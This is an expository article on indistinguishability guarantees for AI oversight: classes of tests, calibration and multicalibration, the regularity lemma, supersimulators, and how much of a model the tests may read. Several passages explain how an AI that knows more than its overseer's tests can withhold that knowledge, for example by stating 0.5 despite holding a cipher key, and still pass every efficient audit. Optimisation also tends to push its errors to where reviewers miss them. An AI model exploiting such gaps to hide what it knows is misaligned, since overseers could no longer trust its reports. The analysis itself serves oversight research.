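# Choosing the class of tests in indistinguishability guarantees for AI oversight

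## What an indistinguishability guarantee says, and why it needs a class of tests

An indistinguishability guarantee is a mathematical statement about the probabilities that a prediction system, such as an AI model, assigns to claims. It holds when no test in a stated class can tell the real answers from answers drawn at random with those probabilities, apart from a small error. The idea comes from cryptography, where a string of bits counts as random if no efficient procedure can tell it from coin tosses. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applied it to predictions about single events, such as whether a patient will survive five years or a borrower will repay a loan. Researchers in AI oversight have since adopted it.

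Developers train an AI system by rewarding good answers, which works only while someone can tell which answers are good. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "scalable oversight" to mean the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when humans can't efficiently judge it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes too many large, complex changes to a software project for an expert to review carefully during training. The overseer may then have to rely on a system's stated probabilities, such as the probability that a function returns the right value. The system knows more than the overseer, so the overseer can't check these probabilities by working out the answers. Spot checks are of limited help because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues, optimisation concentrates an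 AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

The overseer also cannot demand the correct probability, because even basic Bayesian inference, which derives probabilities from evidence, takes exponential time in general on networks of moderate size. AISI therefore suggests the weaker requirement that the AI's outputs be outcome indistinguishable from the correct probabilities.

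### Tests and their advantage

A case, *x*, is whatever the system receives, such as a claim, a patient's file or a piece of code. Its outcome, *y*, is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An outcome supplied by a person or a measurement is the case's label. The predictor, *p*, is the function that gives the AI's stated probability, *p(x)*. The true probability is *p\*(x)*, which is 0 or 1 when the facts already settle the claim.

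Anyone who holds a predictor can use it to make up outcomes. Draw a case in the ordinary way, then toss a coin that lands "true" with probability *p(x)*, and write down the result as if it were real. A test, which the technical literature calls a distinguisher, receives a case with one outcome, real or made up, and perhaps the AI's prediction as well. It answers accept or reject. The test's advantage is the gap between how often it accepts real outcomes and how often it accepts made-up ones. Dwork and colleagues say that a predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability, for a class of tests $\mathcal{A}$ and an error $\varepsilon$, if every test $A$ in the class obeys

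$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(x, y; p) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A(x, \tilde{y}; p) = 1\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $y$ is the real outcome, $\tilde{y}$ is the made-up one, and 1 means accept. The *p* after the semicolon stands for the test's access to the predictor, which can range from none to its full code. A single predictor has to satisfy the inequality for every test. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) stress this in *Beyond Bernoulli*, where they extend the definition to outcomes with more than two values.

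An AI passes a test when the test's advantage is at most $\varepsilon$. If the test accepts 3% of real outcomes, it should also accept 3% of the made-up ones. Dwork and colleagues point out that a higher acceptance rate may be worse here, unlike in the older literature on weather forecasting, where forecasters wanted to pass tests as often as possible.

The advantage has a second form, which makes it easier to see what a test can catch. For a given test, let *f(x)* be the probability that it accepts case *x* with outcome 1, minus the probability that it accepts the same case with outcome 0. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, prove that

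$$\text{advantage} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,(p(x) - p^*(x))\big]\Big| .$$

This is because, in each case, the made-up outcome is more likely than the real one to be "true" by *p(x) − p\*(x)*, and *f(x)* measures how much that difference changes the test's answer. So a test detects a predictor's errors to the extent that *f* aligns with them.

Both forms average over cases, which limits what a small $\varepsilon$ guarantees. If a test looks only at a group that makes up 1% of cases and rejects everything else, its advantage cannot exceed 0.01, however bad the predictions in that group are. A guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ therefore gives the group no protection. An overseer who looks at many cases together also needs a smaller error on each. Dwork and colleagues show, for tests that can query the predictor freely and draw real cases beforehand, that an error of $\varepsilon/m$ on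 single cases is enough to keep the advantage on *m* cases within $\varepsilon$. For 100 cases and a tolerance of 0.05, an error of 0.0005 per case is enough.

### Calibration and its stronger relatives

Several older standards for predictions are equivalent to outcome indistinguishability for particular classes of tests. The best known is calibration. The others come from research on fairness, where researchers worried that a predictor might do well overall but badly on some group of people.

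| Property | What it requires | A matching test accepts when |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Among cases given probability *v*, about a fraction *v* turn out true | the prediction is *v* and the outcome is true |
| Multiaccuracy | In every group *S* that the class picks out, the average prediction is close to the fraction true | the case is in *S* and the outcome is true |
| Multicalibration | Calibration holds in every such group *S* | the case is in *S*, the prediction is *v* and the outcome is true |

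Calibration tests use only the prediction and the outcome, not the case itself. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pair of prediction and real outcome has the same distribution as the pair of prediction and an outcome drawn at random from that prediction. They also point out that a predictor that gives the overall average for every case is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one case from another.

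Multiaccuracy has the opposite blind spot, since its tests read the case and the outcome and ignore the prediction. The general definition replaces groups with functions *c(x)* that take values between −1 and 1. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, write it as

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y - p(x))]\,\big| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in the class},$$

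which is the second form of the advantage again, with *c* in the place of *f*. In words, the predictor's errors are nearly uncorrelated with every function in the class. Dwork and colleagues give a case where this is too little. If every claim really has probability 1/2, a predictor that states 0 or 1 at random is multiaccurate for any class of limited complexity, because its errors cancel in every group. Each single prediction is off by 0.5.

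One repair is to require both multiaccuracy and overall calibration, which together are called calibrated multiaccuracy. This is still weaker than multicalibration. For example, suppose a predictor assigns 0.3 to half the claims in each of two equal-sized groups and 0.7 to the other half. In the first group, half the claims are true at either prediction. In the second, 10% of the claims assigned 0.3 are true, and 90% of those assigned 0.7. Across both groups, the figures are 30% and 70%, so the predictor is calibrated overall, and its average prediction in each group is correct at 50%. Yet within the first group, the predictions carry no information about which claims are true. A multicalibration test that accepts only true claims from the first group that were assigned 0.3 detects this error with an advantage of 0.05, because claims from that group with that prediction make up a quarter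 of all cases and the prediction is off by 0.2 on them.

Casacuberta and colleagues rank the three group standards in tiers. Calibrated multiaccuracy takes about the same resources as multiaccuracy, while multicalibration takes more labelled cases, more computation and a larger predictor. The theorems of Dwork and colleagues also set a stricter bound on the tests for multicalibration. Suppose the smallest group holds 1% of cases and the overseer tolerates an error of 0.1 within it. For multiaccuracy, it is enough that every test has advantage at most 0.001. For multicalibration with ten possible prediction values, the bound is 0.00001.

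### A thousand claims at one half

Suppose an AI states a probability of 0.5 for each of 1,000 claims, and 500 of them are true. The true claims all have a feature that the false ones all lack, and only a large computation can detect it. Any smaller computation does no better than chance at guessing whether a claim has the feature. The claims are a sample from a far larger set, so a small test cannot simply store a list of the answers.

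This AI is perfectly calibrated and passes every test that cannot read the feature. Its probability is 0.5 too low for each true claim and 0.5 too high for each false one. A test whose behaviour is unrelated to the feature gives those errors equal weight on average, so they cancel. For example, a test that accepts whenever the outcome is "true" accepts 500 of the 1,000 real outcomes and about 500 of the made-up ones.

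We now add a test that is large enough to read the feature and accepts when the outcome and feature agree. It accepts all 1,000 real outcomes, because they always agree with the feature, but only about 500 of the AI's outcomes, because those are fair coin tosses. The advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This advantage comes from enlarging the class of tests, since the AI and its predictions are the same as before.

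A partial cue gives a result in between. Suppose instead that some easily computed cue, perhaps the wording of the claim, matches the feature 60% of the time for true and false claims alike. A test that accepts when the outcome and the cue agree now accepts 60% of real outcomes and 50% of made-up ones, an advantage of 0.1. The AI can pass this test by stating 0.6 where the cue is present and 0.4 where it is absent. This is a small improvement, lowering the average distance between stated and true probability from 0.5 to 0.48.

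Dwork and colleagues, who open with a similar example, hold that when no small test can do better than 0.5, that number captures the best computationally feasible understanding of the world. An observer with limited computing power would notice no difference if the world settled each case by a coin toss. They also acknowledge that outcome indistinguishability can leave in place an incorrect model that no efficient inspection detects. This is hardly a fault in a forecaster with no more computing power than the tests. It is more serious in oversight, where the AI may be able to run computations that the tests cannot. An AI that had read the feature in all 1,000 claims and withheld the result would state the same 0.5 and pass the same small tests.

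### The two extremes

Hu and colleagues prove that if the overseer allows every possible test, the largest advantage equals the average absolute error of the predictions, $\mathbb{E}\,|p(x) - p^*(x)|$. With a smaller class, the largest advantage can be lower but never higher. Their proof uses the test *f(x)* that equals +1 wherever the prediction is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, so each error counts in full and none cancel. In the example of the 1,000 claims, the test that compares outcome and feature does this with the signs swapped, and its advantage of 0.5 is the AI's average absolute error.

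So if all tests are allowed, a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means that the stated probabilities are within 0.01 of the true ones on average. But the test that enforces this has to encode, for every case, whether the AI's probability is too high or too low. When a claim is simply true or false and the AI's probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the direction of the error gives the answer, so an overseer with such a test would not need the AI. Labels don't solve this problem either. Dwork and colleagues note that if the truth follows no pattern, a learner can get close to it on average only by observing the outcome of nearly every case.

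The opposite extreme is a class whose tests all ignore the outcome. Their *f* is zero everywhere, so every predictor passes them and the guarantee is empty. Adding the single test that accepts when the outcome is "true" adds little, because it checks only the overall rate. An AI that gave probability 0 to all 500 true claims and probability 1 to all 500 false ones would pass it perfectly.

Every useful class lies between these extremes, and a well-chosen one can be a better target than accuracy. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must detect obstructions but has too little training data to bring its error below about 1%. The remaining errors might all involve pedestrians and parked vehicles, or they might all involve leaves. If the class contains the tests that pick out serious obstructions, a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01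 can be preferable to one that has 0.1 for both.

Errors outside the chosen class of tests go unchecked, and they may not be there by accident. If *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is right about optimisation pressure, an AI trained against a weak class will tend to have its remaining errors where the tests in that class can't detect them. Anyone choosing a class has to ask what a pass would mean given those errors. They also have to ask how much computation it takes to run the tests and to build a predictor that passes them, and how many labels are needed, since a test's advantage can be measured only against real outcomes.

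### Training against a class and auditing with one

Developers can train a predictor until it passes the tests in a class, or an overseer can use the class to audit a predictor that someone else has finished.

Both rely on an auditor, a procedure that searches the class for a test the predictor fails. The simplest auditor tries every test in turn and estimates its advantage from labelled cases and made-up outcomes. The training method of Dwork and colleagues starts with a predictor that outputs 0.5 for every case, then runs an auditor repeatedly. Whenever the auditor returns a test with advantage above $\varepsilon$, the method shifts each prediction by half that advantage, up or down according to the sign of the test's *f*. Each correction lowers the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$. That distance cannot fall below zero, so the loop ends after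 on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

In the 60% cue version of the example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first correction moves the prediction for claims with the cue from 0.5 to 0.55. The next three move it to 0.575, 0.5875 and about 0.594. The test's advantage is then about 0.006, which is below $\varepsilon$, so the loop stops with the prediction a little short of 0.6.

An audit of a finished system runs the search once and does not repair the predictor, so the overseer needs labels and an auditor but not the ability to build or retrain the predictor. A single test with a clearly measured advantage above $\varepsilon$ proves that the guarantee fails. Finding no such test supports the guarantee only if the search covered the class, and trying every test in turn is practical only for small classes.

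If the audit uses the same class of tests as the training did, a pass mostly confirms that the training worked. The AI that states 0.5 for all 1,000 claims would pass every audit that used only small tests, but would fail one that included a test able to read the feature.

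## Fixing the class in advance: all circuits up to a given size

An overseer can define the class by computing power alone. The overseer picks a number *s* and includes every test that a circuit of size *s* or less can compute. A circuit is a fixed network of elementary logic operations, or gates, such as "and", "or" and "not", and its size is the number of gates. The overseer doesn't have to guess which mistakes the AI will make, because the class contains every test within the size limit, including tests that nobody has thought of.

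The truth may be far too complicated for any circuit of that size to compute, so it isn't obvious that a predictor of manageable size can pass so many tests at once.

### The regularity lemma

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that such a predictor always exists. For any truth, any test size *s* and any error $\varepsilon$, some predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ passes every test of size *s*, where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". The bound is the same even if the truth follows no rule. Researchers call this result the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, explain that the name comes from theorems in graph theory showing that every graph is indistinguishable from some simple one.

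One of the two proofs builds the predictor with the same kind of loop as the training method of Dwork and colleagues. The loop starts at 0.5, finds a failed test, shifts the predictions and repeats, but the shift no longer depends on the size of the advantage. For the failed test, *f(x)* is how much likelier the test is to accept case *x* with outcome 1 than with outcome 0. The loop reverses the sign of *f* if necessary so that $\mathbb{E}[f(x)(p^*(x)-p(x))]$ is positive. It then replaces each *p(x)* with $p(x)+\varepsilon f(x)$, raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1.

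In each round, before the adjustment at 0 and 1, the mean squared error falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p-\varepsilon f)^2\big] = 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(p^*-p)\big]-\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^2\big] > 2\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^2 .$$

The first term exceeds $2\varepsilon^2$ because the advantage exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the second is at most $\varepsilon^2$ because *f* lies between −1 and 1. The adjustment at 0 and 1 cannot increase the squared error, since the true probabilities also lie in that range. The initial prediction of 0.5 is within 0.5 of every true probability, so the squared error starts at 0.25 or less and the loop runs for at most $0.25/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. That is 25 rounds for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2,500 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Trevisan and colleagues give a limit of $1/\varepsilon^2$, which agrees with this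 one because they put outcomes on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles every error.

In Dwork and colleagues' version of the loop, each round adds at most 3*s* gates to the predictor. These gates make up two copies of the failed test, one for each outcome, and the arithmetic that combines them with the earlier prediction. Twenty-five rounds therefore add at most 75*s* gates. If the tests have up to a million gates, the predictor could need roughly 75 million.

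The predictor must be larger when a question has more than two possible answers. Hu and Vadhan show that its size need only grow polynomially in the number of possible answers, *L*, but that for multicalibration, and even for calibrated multiaccuracy, it grows exponentially in *L*. They prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general, even when the class contains a single, extremely simple test.

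### What a pass implies about accuracy

The lemma doesn't promise accurate predictions. Trevisan and colleagues point out that the predictor may make many mistakes, provided that the tests can't tell the cases where it is too high from the cases where it is too low. They do prove a limit on those mistakes when every claim is simply true or false. Let *q* be any predictor of about size *s*. On the scale from 0 to 1, a predictor *p* that passes every test of that size satisfies

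$$\mathbb{E}\,|p(x)-p^*(x)| \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\,|q(x)-p^*(x)| + \varepsilon .$$

So if some million-gate circuit answers 95% of the claims correctly, an AI that passes all tests of about that size with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ has an average error of at most 0.11. The overseer doesn't need to know which circuit it is.

If no circuit of size *s* does better than chance, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims at 0.5, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the inequality is vacuous. To pass, the AI therefore has to do only roughly as well as a small computation could, and it can withhold anything more it knows.

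### Finding a failed test

The proof requires only that a failed test exist, but a developer running the loop or an overseer auditing a finished AI has to find one. Trying every circuit is infeasible, because circuits of 1,000 gates can compute every yes-or-no function of eight bits, and there are $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) such functions.

The other proof by Trevisan and colleagues avoids the search, but it gives no practical recipe for a predictor either. They consider a game in which one player picks a simple predictor and the other picks a test. By a standard theorem of game theory, either some random mixture of simple predictors passes every test, or some random mixture of tests catches every simple predictor. No mixture of tests can catch them all, because a simple predictor can estimate the mixture's average response to each case and then state the true rate among all cases with the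 same response, which leaves the mixture with nothing to detect. An overseer therefore can't avoid the search by committing in advance to one well-chosen test or to a random mixture of tests.

Computer scientists call the search for a failed test weak agnostic learning. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) defines it with two thresholds, $\alpha$ and $\beta \le \alpha$. The learner receives random examples, each a case *x* with a number *z* between −1 and 1. If some function *h* in the class has $\mathbb{E}[h(x)z] \ge \alpha$, the learner must, with high probability, return a function *h′* with $\mathbb{E}[h'(x)z] \ge \beta$. The learning is agnostic because nobody assumes that any function in the class explains the numbers well, and weak because $\beta$ may be far below $\alpha$.

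Such a learner becomes an auditor when *z* is the AI's error on each labelled case, $y - p(x)$, because $\mathbb{E}[f(x)(y-p(x))]$ is the advantage up to its sign. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.02$. Whenever some test has an advantage of 0.1, the auditor finds one with an advantage of at least 0.02. The loop can then take steps of 0.02, each of which lowers the squared error by at least 0.0004. It still finishes, but may need up to 625 rounds instead of 25.

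For a rich class of circuits, however, an efficient learner probably does not exist. Dwork and colleagues note that, for arbitrary classes, searching for a violated constraint requires agnostic learning, which they describe as notoriously hard. For example, suppose one bit of each claim's encryption under a secret key determines whether the claim is true. A small circuit with the key built in computes every answer, so the class contains a test with an advantage of 0.5 against an AI that always states 0.5. But an auditor that could find such a test from labelled claims could also distinguish the cipher's output from random bits, which a good cipher prevents. An efficient audit would therefore find nothing, even though the guarantee fails badly. Even an AI that had obtained the key could state 0.5 throughout without any efficient audit detecting it.

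An overseer can conclude less from a clean audit because any practical search covers much less than the whole class of circuits up to size *s*. Using a capable AI to search doesn't remove the worst case, in which a distinguishing circuit exists but is as hard to find as a cipher's key, though the mistakes that AI systems actually make may be easier to find.

### Linear and kernel tests

Some classes are infinite and still easy to search. The simplest starts from a fixed list of numerical features, $\Phi(x)$, such as the numbers by which a language model represents a text internally. Each test function is a weighted sum of the features, $f(x) = w \cdot \Phi(x)$, with a weight vector *w* of length at most 1. The auditor can calculate the most damaging test directly:

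$$\max_{\|w\| \le 1}\ \mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot\Phi(x)\,(y-p(x))\big] \;=\; \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(x)\,(y-p(x))\big]\Big\| .$$

Multiplying each case's features by the AI's error on that case and averaging the results gives a vector that points in the direction of the worst test. The vector's length is that test's advantage. In the earlier example, a cue agrees with the truth 60% of the time and the AI always states 0.5. With a single feature, +1 when the cue is present and −1 when it is absent, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is the advantage found before.

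Kernel tests extend this to far more features than anyone could write down. A kernel is a formula, *k(x, x′)*, that gives the inner product of two cases' features without listing them. The squared length of the average is then the average, over all pairs of cases, of the kernel value times the AI's errors on the two cases. With 1,000 labelled cases, this means adding a million terms, which a computer can do quickly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, point out that a polynomial kernel on yes-or-no features covers every group of cases that a decision tree of limited depth can pick out.

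Farina and Perdomo's main result applies such tests to generated outputs. At each step, the algorithm receives some features, such as the text so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next outcome, such as the next token (a word or piece of a word). It then receives the actual outcome. They assume nothing about where the outcomes come from, so an adversary may choose them.

The algorithm corrects for its past mistakes, an approach called defensive forecasting. Roughly, when there are two outcomes, it adds up its past errors for each probability *p* that it might state next, giving an error more weight if the earlier case and prediction resemble the present case and *p*. If the total is positive for every *p*, its predictions in similar situations have been too low, and it states 1. If the total is negative for every *p*, it states 0. Otherwise it states a value at which the total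 is about zero, or picks at random between two neighbouring values. Whatever the outcome, the new error is not expected to push the accumulated error further in its current direction. After *T* steps the accumulated error is therefore at most proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, and the average error per step to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With more outcomes it is harder to find a prediction that balances the errors, and Farina and Perdomo do this with recent algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of outcomes.

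For text, the tests are linear in a frozen language model's representation of the preceding tokens. If the representations and the tests' weights both have length at most 1, the average gap between real and generated tokens after $T$ tokens is at most $4/\sqrt{T}$ for all such tests at once, which is 0.1 after 1,600 tokens and 0.01 after 160,000. With a moderate number of features, the running time is nearly proportional to the number of tokens. Earlier methods either handled only two outcomes or had to go through the tests one by one.

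The efficiency comes from restricting the tests to weighted sums of chosen features, so a mistake that no such sum can detect is missed, however large it is. The bound also scales with the length of the weight vector, so a test whose weight vector is ten times as long needs 100 times as many steps for the same assurance. In the text example, the outcome is the next token of some source text, so the guarantee makes the generated probabilities match the patterns in that text, including its errors. To check whether claims are true, an overseer would still need labels for truth and features that carry some information about it.

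### Passing tests larger than the predictor

The regularity lemma produces a predictor larger than the tests it passes. Hu and Vadhan stress that, in related results, the polynomial limit on the tests is fixed first, and the predictor that exists for that limit has a larger polynomial size. If this were unavoidable, there could be no guarantee that a predictor small enough for an overseer to run would pass the tests of a more powerful AI.

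For years this looked unavoidable. Trevisan and colleagues fix a size *s* and construct a function that no predictor of that size can match well. They draw the function at random from a family in which any *t* answers behave like independent coin tosses, with *t* somewhat larger than *s*. A given circuit of size *s* is so unlikely to match the function on many more than half the cases that, for most draws, no circuit of that size matches it on more than about 55%. But the function is a polynomial with about *t* coefficients, so a circuit only moderately larger than *s* can compute it exactly. A test that computes the function and accepts when the outcome agrees with it will accept every real outcome but at most about 55% of those made up by a predictor of size *s*, an advantage of at least about 0.45.

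Trevisan and colleagues gave another counterexample of the same kind. In 2018, Chen, Chung and Liao proved that any predictor that uses the tests only as black boxes must call them on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Dwork and Tankala (2025) nevertheless showed in *Supersimulators* that small predictors can pass much larger tests. They call such a predictor a supersimulator. They later included the result in a longer paper, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, revised in April 2026.

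Dwork and Tankala avoid the counterexamples by choosing the predictor's size after the truth is fixed. The counterexamples rule out the claim that, for every size *s* and every truth, some predictor of size *s* passes all tests of size $s^k$, where *k* is above 1. In these constructions, the adversary sees *s* first and then builds a truth just too complex for predictors of that size. Dwork and Tankala instead prove that for every truth, there is some size *s*, below a limit that doesn't depend on the truth, at which a predictor of size *s* passes all tests of size $s^k$. This is possible because a truth that is too complex for predictors of one size may not be too complex for predictors of another.

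The proof uses the same loop, but lets the class grow along with the predictor. Suppose *k* = 100, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and *n* is the number of bits that describe a case. The loop starts with a size of *n* and checks whether the current predictor passes all tests of size $n^{100}$. If it does, the search ends. If it doesn't, the loop adds the failed test to the predictor, whose size rises to about $n^{100}$, and then checks tests of size $(n^{100})^{100}$. Each failure still lowers the squared error by more than 0.01, so at most 25 failures can occur before some size succeeds. Dwork and colleagues had in effect proved this in 2020 for tests that can read the predictor's code, but did not draw out the consequence.

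The limit on *s* is enormous because every failure raises the size to the 100th power. After 25 failures, the exponent is about $100^{25} = 10^{50}$. Dwork and Tankala's example, with the same *k* and $\varepsilon$, puts *s* somewhere between *n* and $n^{10^{300}}$. A table of the answers to every possible case has about $2^n$ entries, and a predictor that contains it passes every test trivially. Their limit exceeds the size of that table until a case is more than about $10^{303}$ bits long, so with these settings the theorem guarantees nothing at any realistic length. The theorem describes how sizes grow as *n* tends to infinity, where any polynomial with a fixed exponent eventually falls below $2^n$.

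The proof allows any rule for how much larger the tests should be than the predictor, so less ambitious settings give smaller bounds. If the tests are only ten times the predictor's size and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, there are at most six failures. Each failure adds two copies of a test ten times as large as the predictor, which multiplies the predictor's size by about 21. Some size below $21^6$, or about 86 million, times the starting budget must therefore work. A much smaller size may also work. If the truth depends on a feature that no test of size $n^{100}$ can detect, and nothing simpler gives a clue to it, the constant prediction of 0.5 passes immediately.

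### What supersimulators offer a weak overseer

A supersimulator is a weak predictor that passes strong tests. Suppose an overseer holds a small trusted predictor, and a much larger AI tests its probabilities for errors. The theorem shows that a predictor of suitable size can be chosen so that the AI will find no single test with an advantage above $\varepsilon$, even if the test is polynomially larger than the predictor. So a small predictor can pass the tests of a far more powerful AI, and passing them does not prove that the predictor is powerful or accurate. Dwork and Tankala give an example in which no polynomial-size circuit can approximate the truth, yet a polynomial-size supersimulator exists.

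In oversight, the AI is usually stronger than the overseer's tests, and the theorem doesn't make weak tests any better at catching a strong predictor.

An overseer who wants to use a supersimulator also has to find the right size. In practice the budget is fixed first, whatever the truth turns out to be, so the counterexamples can apply: for any fixed *s*, there are truths on which every predictor of that size fails a moderately larger test. To check whether a given size works, the overseer would have to search for tests that are larger than the predictor and that it fails. This is the hard search described earlier, over an even richer class.

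The limit on *s* also depends on the error $\varepsilon$. Its exponent is exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the theorem is useful mainly for constant errors such as 0.1, which are too large for an overseer who worries about rare failures.

### Training by minimising squared loss

Developers usually train a network to minimise a loss, such as the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, rather than run a loop over failed tests. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok et al., 2023) proves that this can have the same effect. A network with the lowest possible squared loss among all networks of its size is multicalibrated for groups that smaller networks can pick out, except at a bounded number of "unlucky" sizes.

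As Dwork and Tankala observe, the reason resembles the one for supersimulators: accuracy can't jump substantially at many different sizes. Suppose a small network computes a test that the best network of some size fails with an advantage above 0.1. Adding the small network as a correction gives a slightly larger network whose squared loss is lower by more than 0.01. Consider a series of sizes, each large enough to fit the previous network and one correction. Always predicting 0.5 already gives a squared loss of 0.25, so the best network can fail at no more than 25 sizes in the series, however long the series is.

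A developer can't tell in advance which sizes are unlucky, but Błasiok and colleagues give a way to avoid them. They add a penalty for size to the loss and let training choose both the size and the network. When the total of loss and penalty is as low as possible, no correction made by a small addition to the network can lower the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

This theorem connects ordinary training with a guarantee over a whole class of tests, without anyone having to list them. But it assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss or comes very close. Błasiok and colleagues set aside computation time, and acknowledge that current bounds on how well training performance carries over to new cases seem too loose to explain networks in practice. Minimising the loss over all networks of a given size also includes the hard search, because a procedure that always succeeded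 would have to find any correction a small network could supply. When the loss levels off, a developer can't tell whether training has reached the minimum or stalled above it, because the minimum is unknown. In the cipher example, a network that kept predicting 0.5 would show a steady squared loss of 0.25, while a network of moderate size with the key built in would have a loss of zero.

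## How much of the AI system the tests may see

What a class of tests can detect depends on both the size of the tests and what they may read. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years. At every level, the board receives a patient's file with an outcome that is either real or generated from the program's prediction, and tries to tell which.

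At the lowest level, the board sees only the file and the outcome. These tests enforce multiaccuracy, so the earlier predictor that outputs 0 or 1 at random still passes when every true chance is 1/2.

At the next level, the board also sees the program's prediction for that patient, so its test can accept whenever the outcome matches the prediction. This test accepts half of the real outcomes and all of the made-up ones, an advantage of 0.5, so the random program fails. Tests at this level enforce multicalibration.

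Query access, which theorists call oracle access, lets the board run the program on any other patient, real or invented, such as someone with the same tumour who is ten years older.

With code access, the board can read the program, which can expose knowledge that the program never uses in its answers. In the earlier cipher example, an AI that has the key but states 0.5 for every claim gives the same reply to every query. If its code contains the key in readable form, a test can use the key to work out whether the claim is true and accept when the outcome agrees, which gives it an advantage of 0.5.

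The description of each case also limits the tests at all four levels. If a patient's file leaves out the facts that decide survival, no test can use them, however large it is. A doctor might easily remove that limit by adding a new measurement to the files. Dwork and colleagues point out that a predictor that passed before may then fail, and that developers can resume training it with the richer files. The total number of corrections still stays within the earlier limit, 25 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, however often someone adds to the files.

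### Queries chosen in advance

Query access adds nothing to the guarantee if the board has to ask all its questions before it sees the case. Suppose the board may study the program for as long as it likes, but then loses access and keeps only a fixed number of bits of notes. When a case arrives, the board has its notes, the file, the outcome and the prediction. Dwork and colleagues show that this access is no stronger than seeing recorded predictions, because a circuit of the same size can have the notes built in. A predictor that passes every circuit of that size therefore also passes the one containing the board's notes.

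So the extra power comes from queries that depend on the case at hand. Queries made in advance may still help a real auditor, who has to search for a test that the system fails and doesn't know which notes to build into it.

### The cost of passing at each level

For tests of size *s*, the regularity lemma gives a bound of $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ at the two lower levels. Dwork and colleagues prove a larger bound, $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, when each test may also make *q* queries.

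The increase comes from the training loop, which in each round adds to the predictor a test that the predictor failed. If that test makes queries, the new predictor has to answer them, so it needs a copy of the old predictor for every query. With ten queries and two copies of the test, one for each outcome, the new predictor contains 20 copies of the old predictor plus the original, so its size grows about 21-fold per round.

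If the tests can read the predictor's code, they have to grow with it, because a test that runs the predictor on even one case must be at least as large as the code. Dwork and colleagues allow the tests' size to be any fixed power of the combined length of the case and the code. If that power is 2, the predictor's size roughly squares in each round, and the bound becomes doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$.

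The table gives rough figures for cases of *n* = 1,000 bits and tests of a million gates. With code access, the tests start at a million gates and grow with the predictor. The loop runs for at most 6 rounds when $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and at most 25 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| What the tests can read | General bound on predictor size | Gates for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Gates for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
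|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, with or without predictions | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ | 18 million | 75 million |
| Replies to ten queries as well | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ | about $10^{13}$ | about $10^{38}$ |
| The predictor's full code | $n^{2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ | over $10^{192}$ | over $10^{100{,}000{,}000}$ |

These upper bounds on the predictor's size hold however complex the truth is, and a particular truth may need a far smaller predictor. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound for code access exceeds the size of a complete table of answers, which has about $10^{301}$ entries for 1,000-bit cases, so it is uninformative at this length. The bound for ten queries is smaller than the table, but no one could build a predictor with $10^{38}$ gates.

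The modest bound in the top row is for the advantage $\varepsilon$, and later work finds a worse power of the error for some definitions of multicalibration. A similar loss already appears when Dwork and colleagues translate between the two standards. To guarantee calibration within $\alpha$ in groups as small as a share $\gamma$ of cases, with $1/\alpha$ possible prediction values, they need $\varepsilon = \alpha^3\gamma$, so $s/\varepsilon^2$ becomes $s/(\alpha^6\gamma^2)$. In the first section's example, with an error of 0.1 and groups of 1% of cases, that is ten billion times *s*.

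### Small tests that only a large predictor can pass

Dwork and colleagues prove that much of the heavy computation required at the upper levels is unavoidable under any construction, provided that certain well-studied problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. Under this assumption, there are some truths for which no predictor whose computation is polynomial in both the tests' size and $1/\varepsilon$ can pass at the top two levels.

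Their main example uses networks of points joined by lines. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. Counting the cliques of size *j* among *N* points appears to take time of at least $N^{aj}$, for some constant *a* > 0, so the work grows steeply with *j*. But someone who can count cliques of size *j* − 1 can easily count those of size *j*. For each point, they count the cliques of size *j* − 1 among its neighbours. They then add up the results and divide by *j*, because the total includes each clique *j* times, once for each of its points.

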